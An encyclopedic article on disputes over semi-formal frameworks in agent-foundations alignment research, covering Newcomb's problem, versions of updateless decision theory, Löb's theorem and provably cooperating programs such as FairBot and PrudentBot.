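# Disputes over what semi-formal frameworks claim in AI alignment research

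## What a semi-formal framework is, and how readers come to disagree about it

AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that act as people intend. One branch, agent foundations, studies idealised agents to work out what it would mean for a reasoning system to choose well, trust its own conclusions or keep its goals stable. It draws heavily on decision theory, the study in philosophy and economics of which option a rational agent should choose. Researchers in these areas often state a theory partly in mathematics and partly in prose. Such a theory is a semi-formal framework if its conclusions depend on at least one undefined term.

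Two readers can study a semi-formal framework for years and still disagree about what it claims, which is a separate question from whether the claim is true. In such an interpretive dispute, a critic refutes a sentence, the author replies that it meant something else, and a third reader defends a version that neither had in mind.

### Why the theory appeared on forums

Much of the early work came out of mailing lists and LessWrong, a community blog on reasoning and AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. The Agent Foundations Forum, a smaller site for technical work, opened around 2015, and the AI Alignment Forum replaced it in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry. The new forum's builders wrote in *Welcome & FAQ!* (2021) that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to organise a young field, but that a website offers immediate publication, easy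 linking and "distributed rating of quality", meaning votes. Between 50 and 100 members could post there without review. Other people's submissions waited up to three days for a decision and appeared on LessWrong in the meantime.

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum and 707 alignment papers from the preprint server arXiv, then grouped them into five clusters by the similarity of their titles and abstracts. Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. The largest cluster, 988 articles on the foundations of alignment, was also the field's historical origin. A few people wrote a disproportionate share of it, including Stuart Armstrong (154 articles), Scott Garrabrant (95) and Abram Demski (94). Kirchner and colleagues describe the aim of this cluster as "deconfusion", the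 attempt to find sound formal concepts where none exist yet. Such posts are often attempts to improve a half-defined term, so haste only partly explains their semi-formal style.

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, made the fullest case for replacing referees with online comments. In *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review* (2017), Dai argued that every specialist on a forum can see all the unfiltered work in a field, that only one of them needs to notice something promising, and that careless public comments damage the commenter's reputation. Dai also thought that updateless decision theory, Dai's own proposal about how agents should plan for what they may observe, would probably not exist without forums, which supplied motivation and collaborators. *Forum participation as a research strategy* (2019) gave the same theory as an example of an idea that Dai put together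 from partial ideas already in circulation. One reader of the 2017 post disagreed. Two anonymous referees had found important flaws in that reader's paper because the journal required them to look at it, and the reader thought they might have ignored it on a forum.

That objection applies directly to undefined terms. A referee can hold a paper back until its author defines a word, but a commenter can only ask for a definition once the post is already public. Whether anyone asks depends on who happens to be reading. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed journal that began inviting papers in 2026, call forum feedback extremely uneven and say that deep expert review often reaches only the most popular work. MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) write more generally in *An alignment journal* that forums avoid the slowness of journals but lose certified quality and institutional standing.

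Theories posted on forums also change without any single text giving the current version. An author posts an idea, concedes a point in the comments, posts an improved version a year later and perhaps drops part of it in someone else's thread, but the first post stays up and people still read and link to it. The same thing happened on a small scale in the Alignment Forum's own FAQ, where commenters pointed out that the reading list for newcomers was out of date and a maintainer agreed, but the old list stayed in the text. The Alignment Journal, by contrast, promises a permanent version of record for each article. Forum theories have no such version, so a critic and a defender can both quote the same theory accurately from texts written three years apart.

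### Newcomb's problem

Many of these frameworks grew out of a single puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave box A behind. She has already made her prediction and left. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

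Both of the standard theories tell the agent to maximise expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of every possible outcome (a number for how much the agent wants it) by the probability of that outcome if the agent acts that way, and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about the "if" in "what happens if the agent does this". Evidential decision theory reads it as ordinary conditional probability, meaning the probability of the outcome given the news that the agent did this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that causal decision theory takes the outcome to depend on the act causally, not merely evidentially. The agent imagines setting the action directly, recomputes whatever the action causes, and leaves everything else as it was.

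Let dollars stand for utility. On the evidential reading, one-boxing is strong evidence that box B is full, and two-boxing is strong evidence that it is empty:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So the evidential agent takes one box. On the causal reading, nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If q is the agent's probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so the causal agent takes both boxes. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves box B empty, so causal agents receive $11,000 on average.

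Causal theorists know this and are unmoved. Yudkowsky and Soares report their standard defence, which they credit to the philosopher James Joyce: the problem rewards irrational people, and an agent who has walked into it can do nothing about that except pick up the extra thousand. The defence draws strength from a companion case. Suppose a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple evidential agent gives up smoking, because smoking would be bad news, though giving it up protects nobody. Here the causal agent, who smokes, seems to have the better of it. (Some evidential theorists add refinements to their theory that let the agent smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares note that those refinements also make it take both boxes.)

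A variant makes box B transparent too. The predictor now fills it if and only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing two full boxes, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who sees both boxes full before choosing can take either $1,001,000 or $1,000,000, and under either theory takes both boxes. The agent could instead choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an action to every possible observation. With two possible observations and two actions, there are four policies. If the predictor errs 1% of the time whatever the policy, their average payoffs are as follows.

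| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| take one | take both | $990,010 |
| take one | take one | $990,000 |
| take both | take both | $11,000 |
| take both | take one | $10,010 |

Under the best policy, the agent leaves behind $1,000 that it can plainly see. Evidential and causal theorists can agree about whether an agent who already sees the million still has reason to follow that policy, and disagree with people who hold that a rational agent chooses policies.

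Suppose the agent is a computer program that, run on a description of Newcomb's problem, outputs "one box". That it does so is a mathematical fact, as fixed as 6,288 + 1,048 = 7,336. But to compare its options, the program has to consider what would follow if its output were "both". Supposing that a fixed mathematical fact were different is called a logical counterfactual, though philosophers more often say "counterpossible". Ordinary logic can't single out what would follow, because anything follows from a contradiction. On the usual mathematical reading of "if", the sentence "If the program outputs 'both', the payoff is $1,000" is true, and so is the same sentence with ten million dollars in it. People reason about logical counterfactuals all the time, as when a mathematician asks what would follow if a conjecture were false, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account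 of such reasoning exists.

### From prose to a machine-checked proof

How much a text leaves to its readers depends on how far its author has taken it towards formality. One small claim about Newcomb's problem can show the steps. In prose it might read:

> Against a good enough predictor, one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers.

Most readers will agree with this sentence, but they may interpret it differently. It gives no figure for "good enough". "Richer" might mean richer on average or richer every time. A "one-boxer" might be someone who takes one box today or someone with a lasting disposition to do so.

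Pseudocode, an outline of a program for human readers, forces some of these choices:

```
prediction = predict(agent)
box_B      = 1000000 if prediction is "one box", otherwise 0
action     = choose(agent)
payoff     = box_B if action is "one box", otherwise box_B + 1000
```

The amounts and the order of events are now definite, and a one-boxer is an agent for whom `choose` returns "one box". But the pseudocode names `predict` without defining it. Suppose it returns "one box" for everybody. In a population where 99% of people take one box, that predictor is right 99% of the time, and the two-boxers get $1,001,000 each. The claim therefore fails against a predictor that fits the usual description. Pseudocode can look like a finished procedure even when the part that contains the whole difficulty hasn't been written.

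Defining the terms mathematically closes the gap. Let p be the probability that the prediction matches the action, and let it be the same for both actions, which rules out a predictor that always gives the same answer. One-boxers then receive 1,000,000p on average, and two-boxers receive 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000. The first amount is larger exactly when 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. This is a full formalization, meaning that every term is defined, so its consequences follow by proof or computation alone. Setting p to 0.99 turns it into a worked example, a fully specified numerical case in which a framework must give a definite answer.

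The last step is to write the claim in a language that software can check. In Lean, one of the most widely used systems of this kind, the part that the prose asserted comes to three lines:

```lean
theorem one_box_richer (p : ℚ) (h : p > 1001/2000) :
    1000000 * p > 1000000 * (1 - p) + 1000 := by
  linarith
```

The first line declares a rational number p and assumes that it exceeds 0.5005. The second states the conclusion. Lean's `linarith` tactic searches for a proof by linear arithmetic.

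Lean and the systems of the HOL family are proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a proof written in a formal language. The author supplies definitions, a statement and either a proof or instructions for finding one. A small core program then confirms that each step follows from axioms, definitions and earlier results by a fixed list of rules. The software does not accept a step just because it seems obvious, and it reports any gap the author has left with a placeholder. Only the core has to be trusted, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof. The software cannot check whether the statement says what its author meant, and a correct proof of the wrong statement is called a misformalization. The three lines above concern a rational number and mention no box, predictor or agent. Only the surrounding English connects that number to a person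 choosing between boxes.

### Five things a dispute can be about

People who argue over a semi-formal framework may be arguing about any of five things, and they do not always notice which.

The simplest source of disagreement is an undefined term that each side interprets in its own way. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed, relies on logical counterfactuals but has no general method for evaluating them, so two of its adherents can work through the same problem and reach different answers.

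Sometimes the wording is definite but doesn't match what the author meant. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the evidential value of one-boxing, although their own figures give $990,000. A critic who attacked the printed number would be attacking a slip. Readers can easily catch this one by redoing the multiplication, but if the error is in a definition, they may have only the author's word to check it against, perhaps given years later in a comment.

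Whether a proof is valid is a separate question, and usually the easiest to settle. Someone who put the $1,000 on the wrong side of the inequality above would get a threshold of 0.4995 instead of 0.5005, and one line of algebra would show the mistake.

A correct proof can still leave open a modelling claim, which is a claim that a formal object stands for some real or intended thing, such as a trained AI system or a rational choice. Two people who both accept the theorem about p can disagree about whether an employer who screens job applicants for honesty is a Newcomb predictor who is equally accurate for honest and dishonest applicants. To resolve this, they need to know more about employers, because further work on the theorem won't help.

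The remaining possibility is that the parties disagree about the standard for judging a theory. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how much utility its followers obtain on average, while causal theorists ask whether an agent following it ever passes up an act that would have left the agent better off with the rest of the world held fixed. Two-boxing is a serious mistake by the first standard and the only sensible choice by the second.

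Such disputes also arise in refereed journals, where texts are fixed, though forums probably make them more frequent. In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow observes that readers still disagree about what part causation plays in the original statements of causal decision theory, and that whole articles have been written about what is "causal" about it. The terms shifted as other people restated the theory. The earliest versions used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causes, and later authors introduced the name and the emphasis on causation.

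### When a dispute counts as resolved

A dispute is resolved when the parties agree on what the claim is and whether it is true. It isn't enough for them to give the same verdict, because two people can both call a theorem true while one thinks it covers all intelligent systems and the other thinks it covers a narrow class of equations. If they agree only on what the claim is, they have made progress by settling the question of interpretation, but they still disagree about whether the claim is true. A dispute is also resolved if everyone agrees that the theorem, as stated, is false.

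A debate that goes quiet does not meet this test. People stop replying to a forum thread because they were persuaded, or because they got bored, got busy or left the forum. One commenter on Dai's 2017 post remarked on how many able contributors had left LessWrong in the preceding years, and each of them presumably left some arguments unfinished. An outside reader can't distinguish their silence from agreement. The original post stays online with its terms still undefined, and the next newcomer who reads it closely can start the argument again. To show that a dispute was resolved, someone has to have written a concession, a corrected statement that the critic accepts, or a shared calculation.

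Newcomb's problem passes only half of the test. Both camps can do both calculations, and neither denies that one-boxers leave richer, but they disagree about what a rational agent should do. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that people split almost evenly on this question and that each half thought the other was being silly. In a 2020 survey, 31% of the 1,071 philosophers who answered the question favoured one box and 39% favoured two, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*. The 48 decision theorists in the survey leaned much further towards two boxes but still disagreed, with 73% for two and 21% for one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*.

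## Updateless decision theory: an example that separated the text from its author's intention

In 2009 LessWrong's readers were discussing a "timeless decision theory" that Yudkowsky had described but not published. One commenter complained that people used the name as though they could read the theory. Dai thought the theory was unlikely to be published soon, and combined ideas from the forum with some new ones in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The result became known as updateless decision theory.

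### The agent as a program

The agent is a program with source code S. Its input X is a string of bits holding all its memories and sense data, and it must return an output Y. Dai asked what follows if S, run on X, returns Y instead of some other string Z. Any program that calls S on X receives Y and runs accordingly. So does any program that calls different code S′ on X, if S′ always gives the same output as S. Dai called effects of this second, wider kind the logical consequences of the choice. He treated the physical universe as one more program that contains S.

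The designer gives the agent a list of such world programs and a utility function over the ways they might run. For each possible output Y, the agent forms a probability distribution P_Y over execution histories E (complete records of how the programs run), calculates

EU(Y) = Σ P_Y(E) × U(E)

and returns the output with the highest total. Nowhere does it update on what it has seen. An ordinary agent that sees a coin land heads gives the tails worlds probability zero. Dai's agent keeps them in the sum, and ignores a world only if its output makes no difference there.

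The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A predictor, by custom named Omega, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with $100, sees heads and updates will refuse, since paying gains it nothing. Dai's agent counts both sides of the coin:

- Pay on heads: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050
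- Refuse: 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

These figures assume a perfect predictor. In Dai's version, the agent has to examine the code of the prediction routine, which the post does not include, and estimate how much paying would raise the chance of a favourable prediction. An increase of more than one percentage point is enough to justify paying.

The estimate comes from a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that "somehow" supplies beliefs about logical consequences. Dai said this was a placeholder, because nobody knew how to assign probabilities to mathematical facts that an agent hasn't yet worked out, a problem known as logical uncertainty. So the formula for EU(Y) is exact, but P_Y, on which every recommendation depends, is undefined.

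### Two copies that must differ

In February 2010 Dai posted a counterexample to the theory. Omega copies an agent, numbers the copies 1 and 2, and tells each copy its number. Each must pick A or B without communicating. If they pick differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

Copy 1 receives the input "1" and, following the 2009 text, looks for the best output for that input. To compare A with B, it needs to know what its own output implies about the output of S on "2". If the outputs must match, A and B are both worth nothing, and the agent gives up on a game that is easy to win. If the outputs must differ, A and B both look worth $10, so the agent may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A, so neither gets paid.

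In Dai's fix, the agent first evaluates every policy as a whole, without considering the input it received, and then looks up what the best policy prescribes for that input.

| Output on "1" | Output on "2" | Each copy receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for best. Both copies run the same calculation with the same tie-breaking rule, so they choose the same row, say the third. Copy 1 then outputs A and copy 2 outputs B. Breaking the tie does no harm because each tied policy is a complete plan for both copies.

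The repaired theory became version 1.1, and the 2009 rule became version 1.0. Dai recalled often describing the agent, in discussions of sample problems, as finding the best function from inputs to outputs. But the 2009 text told the agent to find the best output for the one input it had. Dai had assumed that choosing outputs this way would automatically produce the best function, because the agent accounts for the logical links between its copies. No critic had caught the mismatch, and a game with four possible outcomes was enough to expose it. Some readers still missed the point and explained how they would win the game. Dai replied that the task was to design an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other one it might face.

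The failure doesn't depend on ties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) describes an agent that chooses between a red and a green button, has its memory of the choice erased, and then chooses again, knowing that this is the second try. It gets $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times, and nothing otherwise. Let r be the probability it gives to its other choice being red, whatever it does now. The expected payoff in dollars is then 5r for red and 10(1 − r) for green, so the agent presses red whenever r is above two-thirds. A version 1.0 agent with that prior (its probabilities before any observation) can end up with $5, while a version 1.1 agent picks green twice and gets $10.

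Commenters disputed how much Dai's example proved against version 1.0. One noticed that Dai had considered only two possible beliefs about the other copy. If the mathematical intuition predicts that copy 2 will output B whatever copy 1 does, and that copy 1 will output A whatever copy 2 does, the version 1.0 agents win. Another commenter called this cheating, because anyone free to choose the intuition to fit the answer can make an agent do anything, including the worst thing possible. The first commenter then proposed three general conditions. The intuition must predict the outcome with certainty, the prediction must be correct, and the intuition must also be correct about what would have happened if someone had altered a single output. Agents with any intuition that met all three conditions won the game. But two intuitions met them, one for each winning pair of outputs, and the objector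 still wanted to know how a general procedure would arrive at either.

The objector was right that this left the hard part undone. Strictly, then, whether version 1.0 loses the game depends on a component that nobody had defined. LessWrong's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, rightly says only that version 1.0 "can" choose the worse option in a similar game, "depending on its prior".

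There is little left to dispute about the two rules themselves. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) states both formally. Version 1.1 maximises Σ M(f, E) × U(E) over all input-output mappings f, where M is the mathematical intuition, whose workings the formalism does not specify. Years later, a reader cited Dai's original posts and remarked that the theory precomputes the best policy "by definition". This was the rule Dai had meant to state in the 2009 text, but he pointed to the 2010 correction, and the reader conceded the misunderstanding.

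People kept arguing about how often the repair matters. According to a footnote in Yudkowsky and Soares's 2017 paper, it matters only in problems with several agents. A commenter on *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory* disagreed, and another offered a case with one agent and a predictor. The agent wakes in a red or a blue room and presses one of two buttons. It gets $100 if the predictor thinks it would have pressed the other button had the room been the other colour. The agent has not been copied, but it still has to coordinate its choice with the one it would have made in the other room.

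### Evidence or intervention

When an agent compares whole policies, the policy it supposes itself to have determines the outputs of both copies. The two-copies game therefore doesn't distinguish between supposing in the sense of evidential decision theory and in the sense of causal decision theory, applied here to a mathematical fact. On the evidential reading, the agent conditions on "S outputs Y on input X" and updates its beliefs about everything correlated with it. On the causal reading, the agent intervenes on that output, as if changing one variable in a diagram, and revises only its beliefs about what depends on it.

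The two readings can recommend different actions. Suppose the agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a stranger's program. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. The two programs have different code and neither runs the other, but the agent thinks it 90% likely that they will choose alike. If it conditions on its own output, its expected score is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 for cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates. If it intervenes on its output, and its diagram has no arrow from that output to the stranger's program, defecting scores one or two points more whatever the stranger does, so it defects. A defender of the causal reading could add the arrow, but would need a rule for when two different programs should have one.

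The 2009 text fits either reading. Dai wrote that the agent forms a distribution for each possible output, but did not say that it does so by conditioning. If anything, the passages about tracing a choice through a program's later steps sound causal. Dai has nevertheless said that the original specification was evidential, with the agent conditioning on a distribution that represents logical uncertainty. According to an email from Soares quoted in *Let's Discuss Functional Decision Theory*, this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the paper on functional decision theory, which presents a closely related theory in causal style.

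When asked to explain, Dai said that conditioning seemed simpler and more elegant, and that no compelling argument for the causal style had come up. Dai also granted that the evidential version had unresolved problems and was happy for others to explore the alternative. Part of the reason was historical, since readers who saw Dai's name on a causal-style paper would have wondered why Dai had changed views.

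That shows which version Dai favours, but it doesn't define the conditioning. The probability of E given Y is the probability of both divided by the probability of Y. An agent that can work out that it will output A must give "S outputs B" probability zero, so the formula divides by zero. Dai answers that the agent must still be uncertain about what its own code does, so the theory needs an account of logical uncertainty even for simple problems. Some versions have the agent search for proofs about its output instead. LessWrong still describes logical uncertainty as lacking a proper formalization.

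Some newer work avoids the question by fixing more of the set-up in advance. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that predicts the consequences of an action by conditioning on it, and cites as an advantage that this requires no logical counterfactuals, which are "not yet mathematically well-defined". *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) implements an agent that scores each of a finite set of policies by its worst-case expected reward and acts on the best one, though it also updates its beliefs after each observation. In the paper's Newcomb-like problems, the model of the environment takes the agent's policy as an explicit input, so the agent need not work out how a predictor's behaviour depends on that policy.

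### Dai's list of open problems

By 2023 Dai was "really not sure" that updateless decision theory was even on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai suggested that a related theory might have interested more philosophers if this line of thought had been presented as the discovery of new puzzles instead of as a clear advance. Dai then listed problems and knew of no definitive solution to any of them.

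One open problem is how to define logical conditionals and logical counterfactuals, and whether using either in the theory leads to reasonable decisions. The same question had come up about P_Y fourteen years earlier. Another problem is that the theory assumes an agent can read its own source code and so treat its links with other agents as mathematical problems, which humans cannot do. Humans also seem to care especially about themselves, here and now, and the theory's utility function cannot represent such values. Dai also doubted whether the theory was right to treat different ways of reasoning about one's own place in the world as differences in preference, and asked where such preferences would come from.

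The remaining items concern other agents. Agents may race to commit before their rivals do, and the race can extend to thinking of a commitment first. Game theory in general becomes more confusing than it is for causal agents. Dai also described a population in which random pairs play the prisoner's dilemma. Most of its members are updateless or timeless agents, but a few are causal agents whom nobody can identify. With the payoffs above, if 90% of the population cooperates and the causal agents defect, a cooperator averages 2.7 points and a causal agent averages 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). This is awkward for anyone who defends the theory by arguing that its followers end up richer.

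### What people building updateless agents still find unclear

Writers still have to specify which version of UDT they mean. Demski specifies in *Geometric UDT* (2025) that "UDT means UDT 1.1", but eight months earlier Demski and colleagues had preferred version 1.0. They wanted to show that an updateless agent has no reason to rewrite itself. For version 1.1 the proof takes a few lines. If payoffs depend only on what the agent does, a policy that involves self-modification scores the same as one that produces the same behaviour without it. This result did not satisfy them because version 1.1 makes every choice in one enormous calculation. The agent therefore never has to trust a later self, and no real machine could run the calculation. Version 1.0 decides case by case, but they could prove the result for it only by adding strong assumptions. One proof assumes that the kind of coordination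 failure Dai had found does not occur.

Demski and colleagues also found it unclear what counts as an observation. Observations are easy to list for an agent that learns only through its senses, but a real agent also changes its beliefs by thinking. They suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as the observation, but this creates new technical problems, and they offer only conjectures about how to solve the remaining problems. The agent is also supposed to judge its policies by its earliest beliefs about mathematics, which may be almost arbitrary.

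Cole Wyeth spent a week talking to updateless theorists and reports in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025) that they disagree about how early an agent's commitments should be. On the strongest view, the agent should honour every commitment it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Wyeth objects that if this ignorance extends to mathematics, an agent could follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a calculation. For example, if Omega replaces the coin with a fixed digit of π that the agent had not yet calculated, and asks for $100 every week, the agent keeps paying long after it has calculated the digit.

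In a follow-up, *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, Wyeth argues that designers should want an AI system to keep updating at least until it knows more than they do. Otherwise it may give up real benefits for the sake of worlds its designers know are not their own, which Wyeth counts as an alignment failure. Wyeth suggests that people tempted to adopt the theory themselves start from a reasonably recent set of beliefs, perhaps everything they know now, but is unsure about this.

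The word "updateless" also causes confusion because it suggests an agent that ignores information. When Martín Soto criticised the idea in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant of anything. Soto agreed that it can learn, but said it may still decide in advance not to let certain information affect its actions, for instance because others could exploit its response. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, says that such an agent "in some senses, does not learn". That is, it never changes the probabilities it uses to rank its policies.

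Demski's 2025 post gives a numerical example. An AI system knows that humans value either rainbows or puppies, with even odds, and can find out which within seconds. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Finding out and acting accordingly averages 95, against 50 for always making rainbows, so the updateless system behaves as if it had learned. But suppose each possible set of values also counts, at full weight, what the system would have done in the world where the other set was correct. Always making rainbows then averages 0.5 × 200 = 100, while finding out still averages 95, so the system makes rainbows even after learning that humans want puppies. Demski proposes a bargain between the two hypotheses, in which each gets at least what an updating agent would have given it.

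A commenter accepted the arithmetic but rejected the proposal, because on those assumptions rainbows were the right answer. Demski agreed, provided that the even odds describe what humans want, but argued that if they describe uncertainty about humans' true values, the same policy is a catastrophe whenever those values turn out to favour puppies. Demski eventually traced the disagreement to whether an agent should always maximise its explicit estimate of expected utility or sometimes depart from it to protect values it knows it may have misjudged.

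## Agents that reason by proof: what provability logic settled

Dai's theory left open how an agent could work out what follows from its own output. One early proposal was for the agent to find a proof. Such an agent needs a proof system but no probabilities for mathematical facts. The system is usually Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Since numbers can encode programs and proofs, PA can express statements about what a program outputs and about what PA itself can prove. This makes the set-up exact, but it also means that a strange theorem about self-reference applies to the agent's reasoning.

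### Löb's theorem

Let □φ be the arithmetical sentence "φ has a proof in PA", and let PA ⊢ φ mean that PA does prove φ. It seems harmless for PA to accept □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ") for any sentence φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that PA can prove this only for sentences that it can prove anyway:

> If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

The proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ has a proof, then φ". A standard construction supplies such a sentence for every φ. Suppose PA proves □φ → φ.

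1. If ψ has a proof, then so does □ψ → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If ψ has a proof, PA can check that proof, so □ψ has a proof too.
3. Together these give a proof of φ. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By the assumption, PA then proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ.
5. So ψ has a proof. PA therefore proves □ψ, and with it φ.

If φ is the false sentence 0 = 1, then □φ → φ amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA can prove that claim only if it also proves 0 = 1. An agent that reasons in PA therefore cannot establish in general that whatever it proves is true. This makes it hard for the agent to justify trusting its successor or its own later self. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* describes the problem, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified: an agent can prove that another agent's conclusions will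 be true only if the other agent uses a strictly weaker proof system. Demski and colleagues instead study agents that maximise expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities.

### Two programs that wait for each other

The same theorem helps agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's source code before playing a single prisoner's dilemma. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so two CliqueBots defect against each other if one has an extra comment in its code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects.

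If PA proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit FairBot, since FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It is harder to see what two FairBots do. Each seems to be waiting for the other to move first, so one might expect both searches to fail. In fact they cooperate. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B be "the second FairBot cooperates". From the source code, PA can prove □A → B and □B → A. If "A and B" has a proof, then A and B each have one, so both programs cooperate. PA therefore proves

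□(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B),

and by Löb's theorem it proves A ∧ B. Both programs find the proof and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev. The argument does not work for mutual defection, because a FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and has no rule that makes it defect on finding a proof of defection. Nor does it require identical code. Two FairBots can use different programming languages, and even somewhat different proof systems, and still cooperate.

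This question is resolved. Later papers state the same claim and derive it in the same way. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), for example, repeats the proof in an appendix. The definition is also less sensitive to wording than it looks. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes that differently worded versions kept turning out to be equivalent, including a condition due to James Payor.

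Payor's approach, described in *Modal fixpoint cooperation without Loeb's theorem*, avoids Löb's theorem. Let E be "everyone cooperates", and let each agent cooperate exactly when PA proves □E → E. Then E is equivalent to □(□E → E). If E has a proof, so does the weaker statement □E → E, and everyone cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □E → E, which meets each agent's condition for cooperating. The proof needs no specially constructed sentence like ψ.

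### PrudentBot, and how to compute a match

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. With the payoffs used earlier, that earns it 3 points when it could have had 5. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates only if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1, which is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent, proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

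CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and nobody can exploit it.

FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents. A modal agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent plays against it and against simpler modal agents. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it reads the text of its opponent's code. Provability logic, the study of how □ behaves, reduces a match between modal agents to a finite calculation. Number the levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let □φ be true at a level exactly when φ is true at every lower level. Level 0 has no lower levels, so every □φ is true there. An agent's actual action is the one it settles on as the level rises. In the table, C stands for cooperate and D for defect.

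| Agent and opponent | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |

The calculation always ends, because a match involves only finitely many statements of the form □φ, and once one of them is false at some level, it is false at every higher level. When none of them changes from one level to the next, none will change again.

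The table also shows why PrudentBot's second condition needs the extra consistency axiom. At level 0, where everything counts as provable, FairBot cooperates even with DefectBot. The axiom is false at level 0 and true at every higher level, so the condition ignores level 0. If PrudentBot checked the condition in plain PA, FairBot and copies of PrudentBot would fail it.

Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent needs some such third-party test to cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot. An agent that checks only how its opponent plays against it can't distinguish the two once PA proves that FairBot will cooperate.

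Provability logic can't settle whether PrudentBot is right to defect against CooperateBot. The paper defends defection with a deliberately silly example. A person with a cold can go out and infect friends. The virus "could" mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus plays CooperateBot, and nobody feels obliged to cooperate by spreading it. A reader who thinks CooperateBot deserves cooperation can accept every theorem and still prefer FairBot, which cooperates with it.

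The paper also left open whether any modal agent is the best one. No program can do best against every opponent, because some opponent could cooperate with every program except that one. The same difficulty remains among modal agents, because if two of them ever behave differently, a third modal agent exists that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. Barasz and colleagues suspected that such opponents seldom arise naturally, but could not state this formally.

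### Proofs of limited length

FairBot searches through infinitely many possible proofs, which no real computer can do. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) limited it to proofs of at most k characters. Critch had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider what two such programs would do. All of them, Critch included, first guessed that the searches would run out and both programs would defect. But Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem implies that they cooperate once k is large enough. Roughly, if PA proves for all k that a sufficiently short proof of p(k) would make p(k) true, then PA proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

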